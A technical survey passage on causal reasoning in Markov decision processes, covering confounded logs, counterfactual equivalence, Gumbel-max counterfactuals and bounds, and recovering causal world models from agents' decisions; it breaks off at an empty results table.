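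The conversion is useful because one can infer the noise from a real episode and reuse it. Buesing and colleagues do this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. In their version, the player sees the adjacent tiles and, on each step, about a tenth of the others. Moves have deterministic effects, so the main source of randomness is the layout of the level. They gave their model the true rules and had it learn only the distribution of layouts. Layouts sampled from this distribution were often impossible to solve, which led to large errors in estimating how well a policy would do. When they instead inferred the layouts from logged 50-step episodes of random play and ran the policies on those, the estimates were accurate. It helped that the inference model had trained on the true layouts, which would seldom be available in a real application.

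### Learning from one's own actions

In the converted model, the hidden state affects the action only through the history, and the policy's noise affects only the action. Buesing and colleagues assume, among other things, that there are no further hidden confounders. A log of somebody's real decisions may violate this assumption, as the log from the heater with the faulty switch did.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, set out when a log does show the effects of actions. Suppose $X$ is a set of recorded variables that includes every direct cause of the action $A$, apart from noise that affects only $A$, and includes no effects of $A$. Then for any outcome $Y$,

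$$P(Y \mid X, A = a) = P(Y \mid X, do(A = a))$$

A confounder biases estimates of an action's effect because the action carries information about the confounder. Once all the causes of the action are known, observing the action adds no information about the confounder.

They argue that a learner that acts for itself always meets this condition. Its policy takes its own observations as input, so it has a record of everything that caused its actions, and no unrecorded variable can affect both the action and the reward. The frequencies in its log are therefore causal effects, as are the policy values it computes from them. The argument also covers random exploration and stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, because those versions used the same observations.

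Their example is a football player close to the goal. The player and the opposing goalkeeper are each fit with probability 0.5. The player, who knows whether they are fit, shoots when fit and passes otherwise. A shot scores if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not. A fit player's shot therefore scores half the time, whether the player chose it or somebody else ordered it.

The coach's log records positions and shots but not fitness. Half the shots in this log also scored, because only fit players took them. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, half of them will be unfit, and only a quarter of the shots will score.

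Now suppose the coach wants to know how well it would work to toss a coin near the goal and shoot on heads. A shot ends the attack, and after a pass the team stays near the goal with probability 0.5. If $q$ is the chance that a shot scores, the value $V$ of the coin-toss policy satisfies

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} q + \tfrac{1}{4} V$$

$V$ is 1/3 with $q = 1/2$ from the log, and 1/6 with the interventional $q = 1/4$. The player's own rule scores on 1/4 of attacks, so using $q$ from the log makes the coin look better than the player's rule when it is worse.

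Schulte and Poupart conclude that the problem arises only with logs from someone who saw more than the learner does. In an example they take from other work, a program learns to drive from drone footage that doesn't show the tail lights the human drivers were reacting to. A log of Go games doesn't have this problem, since both players and any later reader see the whole board.

The condition is stricter than the word "online" suggests, because the learner has to take into account everything its policy used. Suppose an agent restarts the boiler and then holds until it gets two cold readings in a row. In runs where the second reading is cold, the agent holds on the third turn only if the first reading was warm, and the next reading is then warm half the time. If it held regardless of the first reading, the next reading would be warm 32% of the time. An agent that looks up only the latest reading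 would therefore overestimate how often holding after a cold reading leads to a warm one. Keeping the whole history avoids this confounding.

### One shop, two MDPs

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the state is fully visible and the log still misleads. Every day a shop's stock $S$ is full (1) or empty (0), the manager orders goods ($X = 1$) or does not, and the shop makes a profit $Y$ of 1 or 0. Three independent factors also matter each day: a handling error $U_1$, which occurs with probability 0.9, and shifts in demand $U_2$ and in prices $U_3$, each with probability 0.1. The functions are

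$$X_t = S_t \oplus U_{t,1}$$
$$Y_t = S_t \oplus X_t \oplus U_{t,1} \oplus U_{t,3}$$
$$S_{t+1} = (S_t \lor X_t) \oplus U_{t,1} \oplus U_{t,2}$$

where $\lor$ means "or", and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Nobody records the errors, which affect the order, the profit and the next day's stock. A process like this, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the reward or next state, is a *confounded MDP*.

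In the log, the stock and the order together determine the error, because $U_1 = S \oplus X$. Substituting this into the equation for profit gives $Y = U_3$, so the average profit is 0.1 whatever the stock and the order. If a program sets the order instead, the error remains random. With an empty stock and no order, the shop makes a profit when exactly one of $U_1$ and $U_3$ is 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same steps give the rest of the table.

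| Stock and order | Chance of full stock next day, logged | Same, order set by program | Average profit, logged | Same, order set by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, no order | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| empty, order | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| full, no order | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| full, order | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The logged columns define one standard MDP and the other two columns define another. Both satisfy the Markov assumption because errors on different days are independent. Testing that assumption would therefore not reveal the problem.

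With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy for a program is to order exactly when the stock is full. This policy earns 8.2 in total, while the manager earns 1. It would be a strange rule for an ordinary shop, but here the errors reverse most of what happens. In the MDP from the log, every policy is worth 1, so the opposite rule, ordering only when the stock is empty, ties with the others. Bareinboim and colleagues wrongly name it as the single best policy for that MDP, and the value of 9 in their table should be 1. A program that followed this rule in the real shop would earn 1.8.

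Their clinic example is a clearer case of a misleading log. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment B to everyone below 0.8 and treatment A to the rest. Suppose A cures patients younger than 0.4 and B cures those younger than 0.3. In the log, A cures nobody, because only the oldest patients get it, and B cures 37.5%. If everyone received the same treatment, A would cure 40% and B 30%. This is an MDP with a single state, and someone who solves it using the logged cure rates picks B, the worse treatment.

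The shop manager's intended order is useful information, however, because it reveals the error. A program that reads the intended order each day and does the opposite makes a profit 90% of the time and earns 9 in total. Bareinboim has proposed that agents should treat their own intentions as evidence in this way. In one of his examples, a gambler's choices depend on how drunk he is, so he should reconsider when he notices that he wants to place a risky bet.

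The gambler is also a counterexample to the idea that learning from one's own actions rules out confounding, since he does not know what drives his choices. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is different, because its interface fixes what its inputs can be. That seems right for a program whose inputs are all logged, but it is less clear for a person, or for a robot whose motors overheat and change its movements without any sensor detecting it.

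### How much causal knowledge a learner needs

No amount of logged data would tell the owner which kind of shop this is. Imagine a second shop with the same manager's rule, where

$$Y_t = U_{t,3}, \qquad S_{t+1} = (S_t \land X_t) \oplus U_{t,2}$$

and $\land$ means "and". Its log has exactly the same probabilities. But here the errors affect nothing except the order, so the logged MDP is the true one and no policy earns more than 1. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every causal model with the graph of their MDP, there is another with the same logged transitions and rewards and different effects of actions. The reverse also holds. A program that has experimented with the orders for years may still be unable to predict what the log would look like with the manager back in charge.

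From this, Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge is "generally indispensable" for finding the best policy. Schulte and Poupart make the narrower claim that causal models help most when an agent learns from other people's data, and that an online learner can choose actions without one. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because for Bareinboim and colleagues, causal knowledge includes knowing whether the data came from watching or acting. They also list online learning as a task that requires no assumptions about the environment's structure. An online learner has this causal knowledge because it knows that it chose the actions itself.

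A table of transitions is still not enough when nobody knows where it came from, so that part of the broader claim holds. For instance, a program that pools its own experience with the manager's log gets a mixture of the two MDPs that describes neither situation. The narrower claim is more useful for deciding when to build a causal model, but it depends on keeping the two kinds of data apart.

With someone else's log, the usual assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues spell this out as two conditions: the history contains every recorded variable that influenced the action, and the remaining noise in the action is independent of the noise in everything else. One can then estimate the value of a policy $\pi$ from runs under the logged policy $\beta$ by weighting each run's total reward $G$:

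$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[ G \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\beta(a_t \mid h_{t-1})} \right]$$

The weights divide out the old policy's contribution to the probability of the history and multiply in the new policy's. The method needs $\beta$ to give some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, and it becomes unreliable when the two policies differ a lot. In the Sokoban experiment, which used data from random play to evaluate skilled play, it was off by more than 80%. In the confounded shop, it fails for a different reason. It assigns every policy a value of 1, and more data would not correct this.

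Even an online learner needs a causal model to answer questions about a particular run. Suppose a fit player passes and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been unfit, so a shot instead of the pass would certainly have scored. The chance estimated from the player's earlier shots is only 50%. Schulte and Poupart call the question of whether the shot would have scored a *hindsight* counterfactual, because it uses what happened afterwards. They distinguish it from a *what-if* question, which asks about another action without using the outcome. An online learner can answer what-if questions from conditional probabilities.

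### What a graph over state variables adds

A standard MDP lists its states without breaking them into variables. Schulte and Poupart instead use a *factored* MDP, in which a state is an assignment of values to several variables, and draw it as an influence diagram, a causal graph with marked decisions and rewards. Their football example has eight states, because three yes-or-no variables record whether the attack is close to the goal, whether the player is fit and whether the goalkeeper is fit. With two actions, a full transition table has 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 entries. In the graph, each player's fitness depends only on its own previous value, and closeness to the goal depends only on its previous value and the action, so eight probabilities are enough to specify every transition.

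The graph also shows how a change in one mechanism affects the process. Suppose a rule change lets the attackers keep the ball after 30% of their shots. This changes only one probability in the factored model, the chance of staying close to the goal after a shot, but it changes eight entries across four rows of the table, and nothing in the table indicates that they belong together. Someone with data from the old rules can keep the other mechanisms and relearn only this one.

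The causal model also allows interventions on the state. An MDP defines only the effects of the agent's actions, so with the states numbered from one to eight, it has no variable to set when the other team replaces an injured goalkeeper. In the causal model, the replacement is an intervention on the goalkeeper's fitness.

If every variable is recorded and each depends only on the previous time step, with independent noise, one can recover the graph from the full table of transition probabilities by checking which earlier variables change the probabilities of each later one. This method fails when causes and effects occur in the same time step. In a driving log with coarse time steps, braking and the car's brake light appear together, and the transition probabilities do not determine which causes the other.

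A graph can also show that a missing variable is harmless. Schulte and Poupart change the football example so that the player's fitness affects the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring. The coach still can't see fitness, but shots now score half the time both in the log and when the coach orders them. Schulte and Poupart also cite work on bandit problems where knowing the graph lets the learner ignore irrelevant variables, which gives better guarantees on how much reward it loses while learning.

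Some dependencies are active only in certain states, which the arrows alone don't show. In the original football example, whether the attack scores depends on the shot, the distance, the player's fitness and the goalkeeper's fitness, which gives 16 combinations. But if there is no shot, the other variables don't matter. Checking the four variables in turn and stopping as soon as one rules out a goal leaves only five cases. Similarly, the boiler's graph has an arrow from each state to the next, but a restart makes the old state irrelevant. The functions in an SCM contain this information, and a learner that uses it can pool its data on restarts from all boiler states.

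Factored models are also easy to join. Suppose the boiler heats a room with 20 possible temperatures and a window that may be open or shut. To combine the two models, one makes the boiler's state an input to the function for the room's temperature and leaves the other functions unchanged. A single table for the combined process would cover 80 states and, with two actions, have 12,800 entries. The combination is valid if each variable has only one function, the arrows form no loop within a turn, and the noise in one part is independent of the noise in the other.

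Connecting a policy to an environment is a combination of this kind, and confounding occurs when the connection violates the condition on noise. The manager and the stockroom share the handling error, so combining the manager's rule with the stockroom's functions, each modelled with its own noise, does not reproduce the shop recorded in the log. A program that sets the orders using its own random numbers satisfies the condition.

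## Decision processes that agree on every policy and differ on counterfactuals

In the causal model of the boiler, the thermometer shows warm when a random number is below 0.8 if the boiler is lit, or below 0.2 if it is out. The model could equally have an unlit boiler give a warm reading when the number is 0.8 or more, since the probability is still 0.2.

The two versions come from the same POMDP but give different answers to counterfactual questions about particular turns. Suppose the boiler was out, the agent held, and the thermometer showed cold. How likely is it that the thermometer would have shown warm if the agent had restarted the boiler? A restart works half the time, and if it had failed, the reading would still have been cold. In the first version, the cold reading means that the number was at least 0.2, so a lit boiler would have given a warm reading with probability 0.6 / 0.8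 = 0.75, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. In the second version, the cold reading means that the number was below 0.8, so a lit boiler would certainly have given a warm reading, and the answer is 50%.

### Equivalence for one agent and for several

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines two ways in which environments can match. Two environments with the same actions and observations are *equivalent* if, for every policy and every history so far, they assign the same probabilities to all later histories. A single agent therefore cannot tell them apart, whichever policy it follows.

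The stronger definition involves several agents that share an environment. If two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, they move to the same next state and see the same observation. To make this precise, Armstrong uses a table that settles every chance event in advance, including those that no agent ever reaches. It lists a starting state $\hat T_0$, a next state $\hat T(s,a,i)$ for every state, action and turn, and an observation $\hat O(s,i)$ for every state and turn. (Armstrong calls the table an "environment policy".) Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries:

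$$\mu(\hat T_0, \hat T, \hat O) = T_0(\hat T_0) \prod_{s,a,i} T(\hat T(s,a,i) \mid s,a) \prod_{s,i} O(\hat O(s,i) \mid s)$$

Here $T_0$, $T$ and $O$ are the POMDP's own probabilities for starting states, transitions and observations. Now let $n$ agents with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ share one table $\tau$. The probability that they see the histories $h_1, \dots, h_n$ is

$$\sum_\tau \mu(\tau) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(h_i \mid \tau, \pi_i)$$

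Two environments are *counterfactually equivalent* if this number is the same in both for every choice of policies and histories. With one agent, this is ordinary equivalence. With two agents that act differently, the condition concerns what each action would have led to in the same run.

The product makes all the entries independent, which is itself a causal assumption. The boiler question then has a third answer, 40%, because the readings of a lit and an unlit boiler no longer depend on the same random number. In Armstrong's setting, connecting two chance events requires adding a hidden state that affects both.

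### Two actions and four outcomes

Armstrong's example lasts one turn. Action 0 leads to outcome A or B, and action 1 leads to C or D, each with probability 1/2. The first environment has one starting state, and the results of the two actions are independent. The second environment has two equally likely starting states, which look the same to the agent. From one, action 0 leads to A and action 1 leads to C, and from the other, action 0 leads to B and action 1 leads to D.

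| Action 0 would give | Action 1 would give | Probability, first environment | Probability, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A | D | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | C | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | D | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both environments, each action gives each of its two outcomes with probability 1/2, so every policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities. But the probability that action 0 would give A and action 1 would give D is 1/4 in the first environment and 0 in the second. If an agent takes action 0 and gets A, then action 1 would have given C with probability 1/2 in the first environment and with certainty in the second.

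Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because each run draws a new starting state and the agent can take only one action in it. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies when a joint probability of this kind follows from the results of all possible experiments. It does not follow here, because one can give the two middle rows any equal probability from 0 to 1/2, and split the remainder equally between the other two, without changing the probability of any history. After A, the probability that action 1 would have led to C can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

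A hidden starting state does not by itself change the counterfactuals. Armstrong describes a third environment with two hidden starting states that determine only the result of action 0, while the result of action 1 remains random. This environment is counterfactually equivalent to the first.

### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong proves that every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent, for any finite number of turns, to a POMDP whose transitions and observations are deterministic and whose only randomness is in the initial state.

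In the construction, a new state consists of an old state, a complete table and a turn counter. The process draws a table at random at the start, with the probability given by the product above, and never changes it. The table supplies the first old state. On each turn, the process looks up the next old state and observation in the table and advances the counter. It needs the counter because the original process draws afresh every time it returns to a state, so the table must have a separate entry for each turn.

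This works because two agents that take the same actions, one in the original process under a particular table and one in the new process starting with that table, pass through the same old states and see the same observations. The table also has the same probability in both processes, so the sum over tables is the same for any number of agents.

The construction turns Armstrong's first environment, which has five states, into a process with 488,281,250 states for a single turn, although eight would be enough. The number of states also grows with the number of turns, which is why the theorem covers only finitely many turns.

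*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) uses a simpler rewriting to search for good policies. Each new state consists of an original state and an infinite list of random numbers, and each step uses up one number. A function $g$ computes the next original state from the current one, the action and that number. This preserves the value of every policy and lets a program compare policies on the same random numbers. Ng and Jordan tested the method on learning to ride a bicycle.

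However, Ng and Jordan's rewriting can change the counterfactuals. For example, if a random number below one half gives A under action 0 and C under action 1, Armstrong's first environment becomes the second. Ng and Jordan point out that a process usually allows many choices of $g$, and they let the user pick a natural one. This is reasonable when only the values of policies matter.

In a deterministic environment that it knows, an agent can learn only about the initial state. Armstrong proves that there is the same information to learn in all counterfactually equivalent deterministic environments. If we group the initial states that produce the same history under every policy, matching groups have the same total probability in each environment. In the example, after seeing A, an agent in the first environment still gives probability 1/2 to the claim that action 1 would lead to C, while an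 agent in the second gives it probability 1.

Even SCMs that agree on every counterfactual probability can be distinct, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out.

### Choosing a model by assumption

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to know whether individual hospital patients would have lived under a different treatment policy. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone took the first action and got outcome 2. One way to model this is to divide a line into segments whose lengths are the outcome probabilities, and use the same random number to pick a segment for either action. If the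 segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would certainly have given outcome 3, but if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would certainly have given outcome 4.

Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative makes 3 less likely and leaves the probability of 2 unchanged. To exclude such cases, Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*, which requires that the outcome change from $i$ to $j$ only if the alternative multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. With two outcomes, this condition determines the answer. Anything that makes a warm reading more likely can then never turn a warm reading cold, so the answer to the boiler question is 37.5%.

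With more outcomes, stability still leaves a choice. Oberst and Sontag use the *Gumbel-max* model, which draws an independent random number $g_j$ from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution) for each outcome $j$ and selects

$$\arg\max_j \,(\log p_j + g_j)$$

This gives each outcome $j$ with probability $p_j$. A counterfactual keeps each $g_j$ fixed and changes only the probabilities, so another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the four-outcome example, the alternative would again have given outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

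Models other than the Gumbel-max model also have this property. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that the Gumbel-max model is the only one if we also assume, as in choice theory, that the outcome is the option with the highest randomly perturbed score. That assumption may suit a model of how people choose between products, but there is no obvious reason for a patient's blood pressure to follow it. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) instead proposes a family of models and chooses the one that does best on a criterion such as low variance in the estimates. This makes the estimates steadier, but doing well on the criterion is not evidence that the chosen model matches the real mechanism.

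The answer can also depend on how the modeller names the outcomes. Suppose Armstrong's two actions are drugs, each of which saves half the patients. If the state records only "recovered" or "died", both drugs have the same outcome probabilities, and stability implies that a patient who died on one would have died on the other. If the state also records which drug the patient took, the drugs have no outcomes in common. Stability then imposes no restriction, and the Gumbel-max model gives the same patient a 50% chance of having survived on the other drug.

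### Bounding the answer instead

The alternative is to compute the range of answers over all the SCMs that fit the MDP. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) lets the noise on each turn select a complete table of next states, as in Armstrong's construction. But it allows any probability distribution over tables that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities, not just those in which the table's entries are independent. The smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities are then the solutions of a linear optimisation problem. This problem grows exponentially with the size of the MDP, but the paper proves that its solutions have simple formulas.

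Suppose the observed outcome had probability $q$, and the outcome in question has probability $p$ under the alternative. If the two actions have no outcomes in common, the counterfactual probability lies between

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p - (1-q)}{q}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

In Armstrong's example, where both are 1/2, the bounds are 0 and 1. If both were 0.9, the lower bound would be 0.89, so the bounds are informative when the process is nearly deterministic.

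When the actions do share outcomes, Lally and colleagues tighten the bounds by assuming stability and what they call *counterfactual monotonicity*. The latter means that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely under another action, and that if an outcome could have occurred but did not, it cannot become more likely under another action. The table applies the methods to the four-outcome example, in which outcome 2 occurred.

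| Outcome | Probability under the alternative | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Gumbel-max | Bounds, no assumptions | Bounds, both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

No data can test either assumption, and Lally and colleagues say that users can drop them where an expert finds them implausible. The assumptions mattered less in their experiments than in this example. In a grid-navigation task with unreliable moves, adding the assumptions reduced the average width of the bounds only from 0.65 to 0.55.

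They also looked for policies that would have done well under the worst compatible model. In the same task, these policies had an average worst-case total reward of −81, compared with −230 for policies based on Gumbel-max. A policy optimised for the worst case should do better in the worst case, so this mainly shows how much can depend on the choice of model. For one simulated patient whose observed treatment ended very badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

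In practice, the transition probabilities are also uncertain because they are estimated from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) combines this statistical uncertainty with the causal uncertainty. In a grid task with more reliable moves, a good policy has a true expected reward of 333. With 10,000 simulated paths, the average bounds on its counterfactual reward are 183 and 398. A million paths narrow them to 241 and 389. Even with the exact transition probabilities, the bounds are 249 and 387, so more data of the same kind cannot close the gap.

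### Which questions need the missing information

Choosing a policy by expected reward does not require knowing the counterfactuals. The expected reward is the sum over histories of each history's probability times its reward, and equivalent environments agree on both. Oberst and Sontag prove that if one works out how each of many observed runs would have gone under a new policy, the average reward equals that policy's expected reward. This holds for every SCM that fits the process, so the average cannot be used to choose between them. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that pooled Gumbel-max counterfactuals were indistinguishable from fresh runs. This confirms that the sampling procedure worked, but another SCM that fits the process would have given the same result.

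Assigning blame, unlike choosing a policy, requires counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag cite malpractice law, under which a patient must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the doctor's breach of the standard of care. When two drugs each save half the patients and a patient dies on one of them, the chance that the other would have saved this patient is 50% if the effects are independent, zero if the same patients respond to both, and 100% if each drug saves exactly the patients the other does not. In all three cases the drugs are equally good choices for the next patient. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how to use a Gumbel-max model to attribute responsibility among several agents, but the shares then depend on that model as well as on what the agents did.

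The same applies to crediting a single action with a result. Lally and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest changes to a run's actions that would have guaranteed a given expected reward under every compatible model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so someone relying on it could conclude that one mistake decided a run when correcting that mistake might not have been enough.

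*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation that researchers call counterfactuals in MDPs. The first is a minimally altered policy that would reach good states with high probability, and it requires only the transition probabilities. The second is an alternative to one observed path, and it requires a causal model.

An explanation of the second kind can still be useful when its causal model is a guess. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid their glucose levels and diabetes status, and trained a treatment policy on the remaining data. Standard estimates rated the policy above that of the simulated doctors, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactuals was just as wrong, as the theorem implies, because it came from the same faulty MDP. But the causal model identified the 10% of patients who had died and,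 according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. The full record of one of them showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals only selected records for a person to check, and the error was in the MDP regardless of which causal model was chosen.

Some ways of choosing a policy depend on more than expected reward. A hospital might refuse any new policy that would kill patients whom the present one saves, even if it saved more people overall. The MDP does not determine how many such patients there are. A policy that uses the agent's intended action, like the program that does the opposite of what the shop manager intends, also depends on a counterfactual, the profit from not ordering on days when the manager meant to order. Here an experiment can measure that profit, because the program can record the intention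 before replacing the action. Park and Lee accordingly define the available counterfactual actions by what an experimenter can do, such as giving two mechanisms different versions of the same input.

One can rerun a simulator with the same random numbers but a different action. In Armstrong's example, this would show whether action 1 leads to C or D in a run where action 0 led to A. But the result depends on which function the programmer wrote, and a simulator can reproduce every probability of a real process while its reruns give the wrong counterfactuals.

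## Recovering a causal model from an agent's behaviour

Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. Two recent theorems cover the remaining case, inferring the model from a policy and a known goal. The first relies on how the agent's decisions change when the environment changes, and the second on how they change when the goal changes but the environment stays fixed.

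### One decision in many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal graph with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. It is coarser than an SCM because it leaves out the functions and the noise. The agent may observe some of the variables before it decides, and its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

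Suppose a seller decides each evening whether to open an ice-cream stall on the beach the next day. $X$ is 1 if the day is sunny, which has probability 0.5. $Y$ is 1 if a crowd comes, which has probability 0.6 on sunny days and 0.2 on other days. Staying closed earns nothing, and opening earns $5X + 5Y - 3$.

The theorem considers *local interventions*, changes to the environment that apply a function to one variable's value regardless of the values of other variables. One such intervention makes the day sunny, and another swaps sunny and dull. Richens and Everitt exclude other soft interventions because defining them can require already knowing the graph. For instance, a new rule that makes the crowd depend on the weather would create a loop if the crowd already affected the weather. The theorem also allows mixtures, where one local intervention happens with probability $q$ and another with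 probability $1-q$. The agent receives the mixture as input and returns a policy.

The *regret* of this policy is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero for every mixture, the policies determine the entire causal graph upstream of the utility, along with its probabilities. Whoever does the calculation must know the utility function and the list of variables, which has to include all common causes. There are three further conditions:

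- The decision must not affect the variables that the utility depends on. Opening the stall changes neither the weather nor the crowd.
- No single decision may be best in every environment, since an agent could then ignore all changes.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. A variable that changed only the spread of the seller's profits, and never their average, would have no effect on the decisions.

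### Finding the point where the decision switches

Suppose the seller knows that tomorrow will be dull. Opening then earns $5p - 3$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of a crowd on a day that someone has made dull. The seller stays closed, from which we can infer only that $p$ is at most 0.6.

To measure $p$, we mix this intervention with another whose profit we know. If the day is dull and a tour company brings a crowd, opening earns 2. With probability $q$ for the first intervention and $1-q$ for the second, opening earns

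$$q(5p - 3) + 2(1 - q)$$

The seller opens when $q$ is low and stays closed when it is high. If the decision switches at $q = 0.5$, the expression must be zero there, so $5p - 3 = -2$ and $p = 0.2$. (Richens and Everitt's worked example mistakenly reverses the two sides of the switch.) Three more mixtures give the rest of the model.

| Intervention, with probability $q$ | Alternative, with probability $1-q$ | Seller switches at | Result |
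|---|---|---|---|
| dull | dull, with a crowd | 0.5 | crowd has probability 0.2 |
| sunny | dull, no crowd | 0.375 | crowd has probability 0.6 |
| no crowd | sunny, no crowd | 0.8 | sun has probability 0.5 |
| crowd | dull, no crowd | 0.4 | sun has probability 0.5 |

Setting the weather changes the probability of a crowd, but setting the crowd does not change the probability of sun, so the arrow runs from the weather to the crowd.

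A second seller with the same records might believe that crowds bring sunshine. One third of the days without a crowd were sunny, so this seller would expect sun with probability 1/3 after hearing that the council will keep people off the beach. In the third row, they would switch at 0.6, so at $q = 0.7$ they would stay closed, although opening would earn 0.25 on average. A seller who never makes such mistakes must act as if the arrow ran from sunshine to crowds.

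In a larger graph, the procedure starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. It holds the variables outside the current path fixed, so each switching point depends on a single unknown probability.

Real agents have some regret. If the first seller may lose up to 0.2, either decision is acceptable in the first row for any $q$ between 0.45 and 0.55. The estimate of $p$ could then be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The procedure may miss weak causal links but doesn't add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute policies with low regret.

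The procedure was tested on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated by a program that computed the best decision and chose at random wherever the regret bound allowed a mistake, so the results are about the procedure and not about trained systems.

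The condition that decisions have no effect on the environment excludes most of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without this condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant and transforms products. Their algorithm extracts causal knowledge from optimal policies and can also use causal knowledge the experimenter already has.

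### One environment, many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed. The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states, at least two actions and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, whether now, on the next turn or eventually. Compound goals arrange these in a sequence or join sequences with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

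The agent has a *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. A maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer may therefore fail often and still have a low $\delta$ if both tasks are hard.

Suppose the agent can see an old boiler that a restart lights with probability 0.3. To extract this number, which we don't know, we give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can choose "restart" now, in which case at most $k$ of the next ten restarts of the unlit boiler must succeed, or "hold", in which case more than $k$ must succeed. After this first action, the agent can't switch to the other condition and can only carry out the restarts.

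With $k = 2$, the first bet wins with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so a perfect agent holds. With $k = 3$, the first wins with probability 0.65, so the agent restarts. The agent switches at the median number of successes, which is 3 here. The procedure subtracts one half from this number and divides by the number of attempts, giving an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the full transition function.

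An imperfect agent may switch early or late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already switch at $k = 2$. If $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the paper proves that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with 100 attempts has depth 201, because each attempt takes two steps and the first action adds one. For the boiler, the error is then at most 0.046 for an agent with a failure rate of zero and 0.145 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. The second agent's bound falls to 0.046 at about ten times the depth. The procedure can still miss rare transitions. If a restart worked only 5% of the time, ten failures in a row would be more likely than not, and the procedure with ten attempts would then conclude that restarts never work.

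The experiments used a simpler procedure that compares a run of failures with a run of successes. For the old boiler, 20 failures in a row are less likely than five successes in a row but more likely than six. Treating 20 failures as equivalent to 5.5 successes gives an estimated success probability of 0.289. However, the agent has to choose well between two outcomes that each have a probability below 0.001, which few people would consider ordinary competence.

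The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
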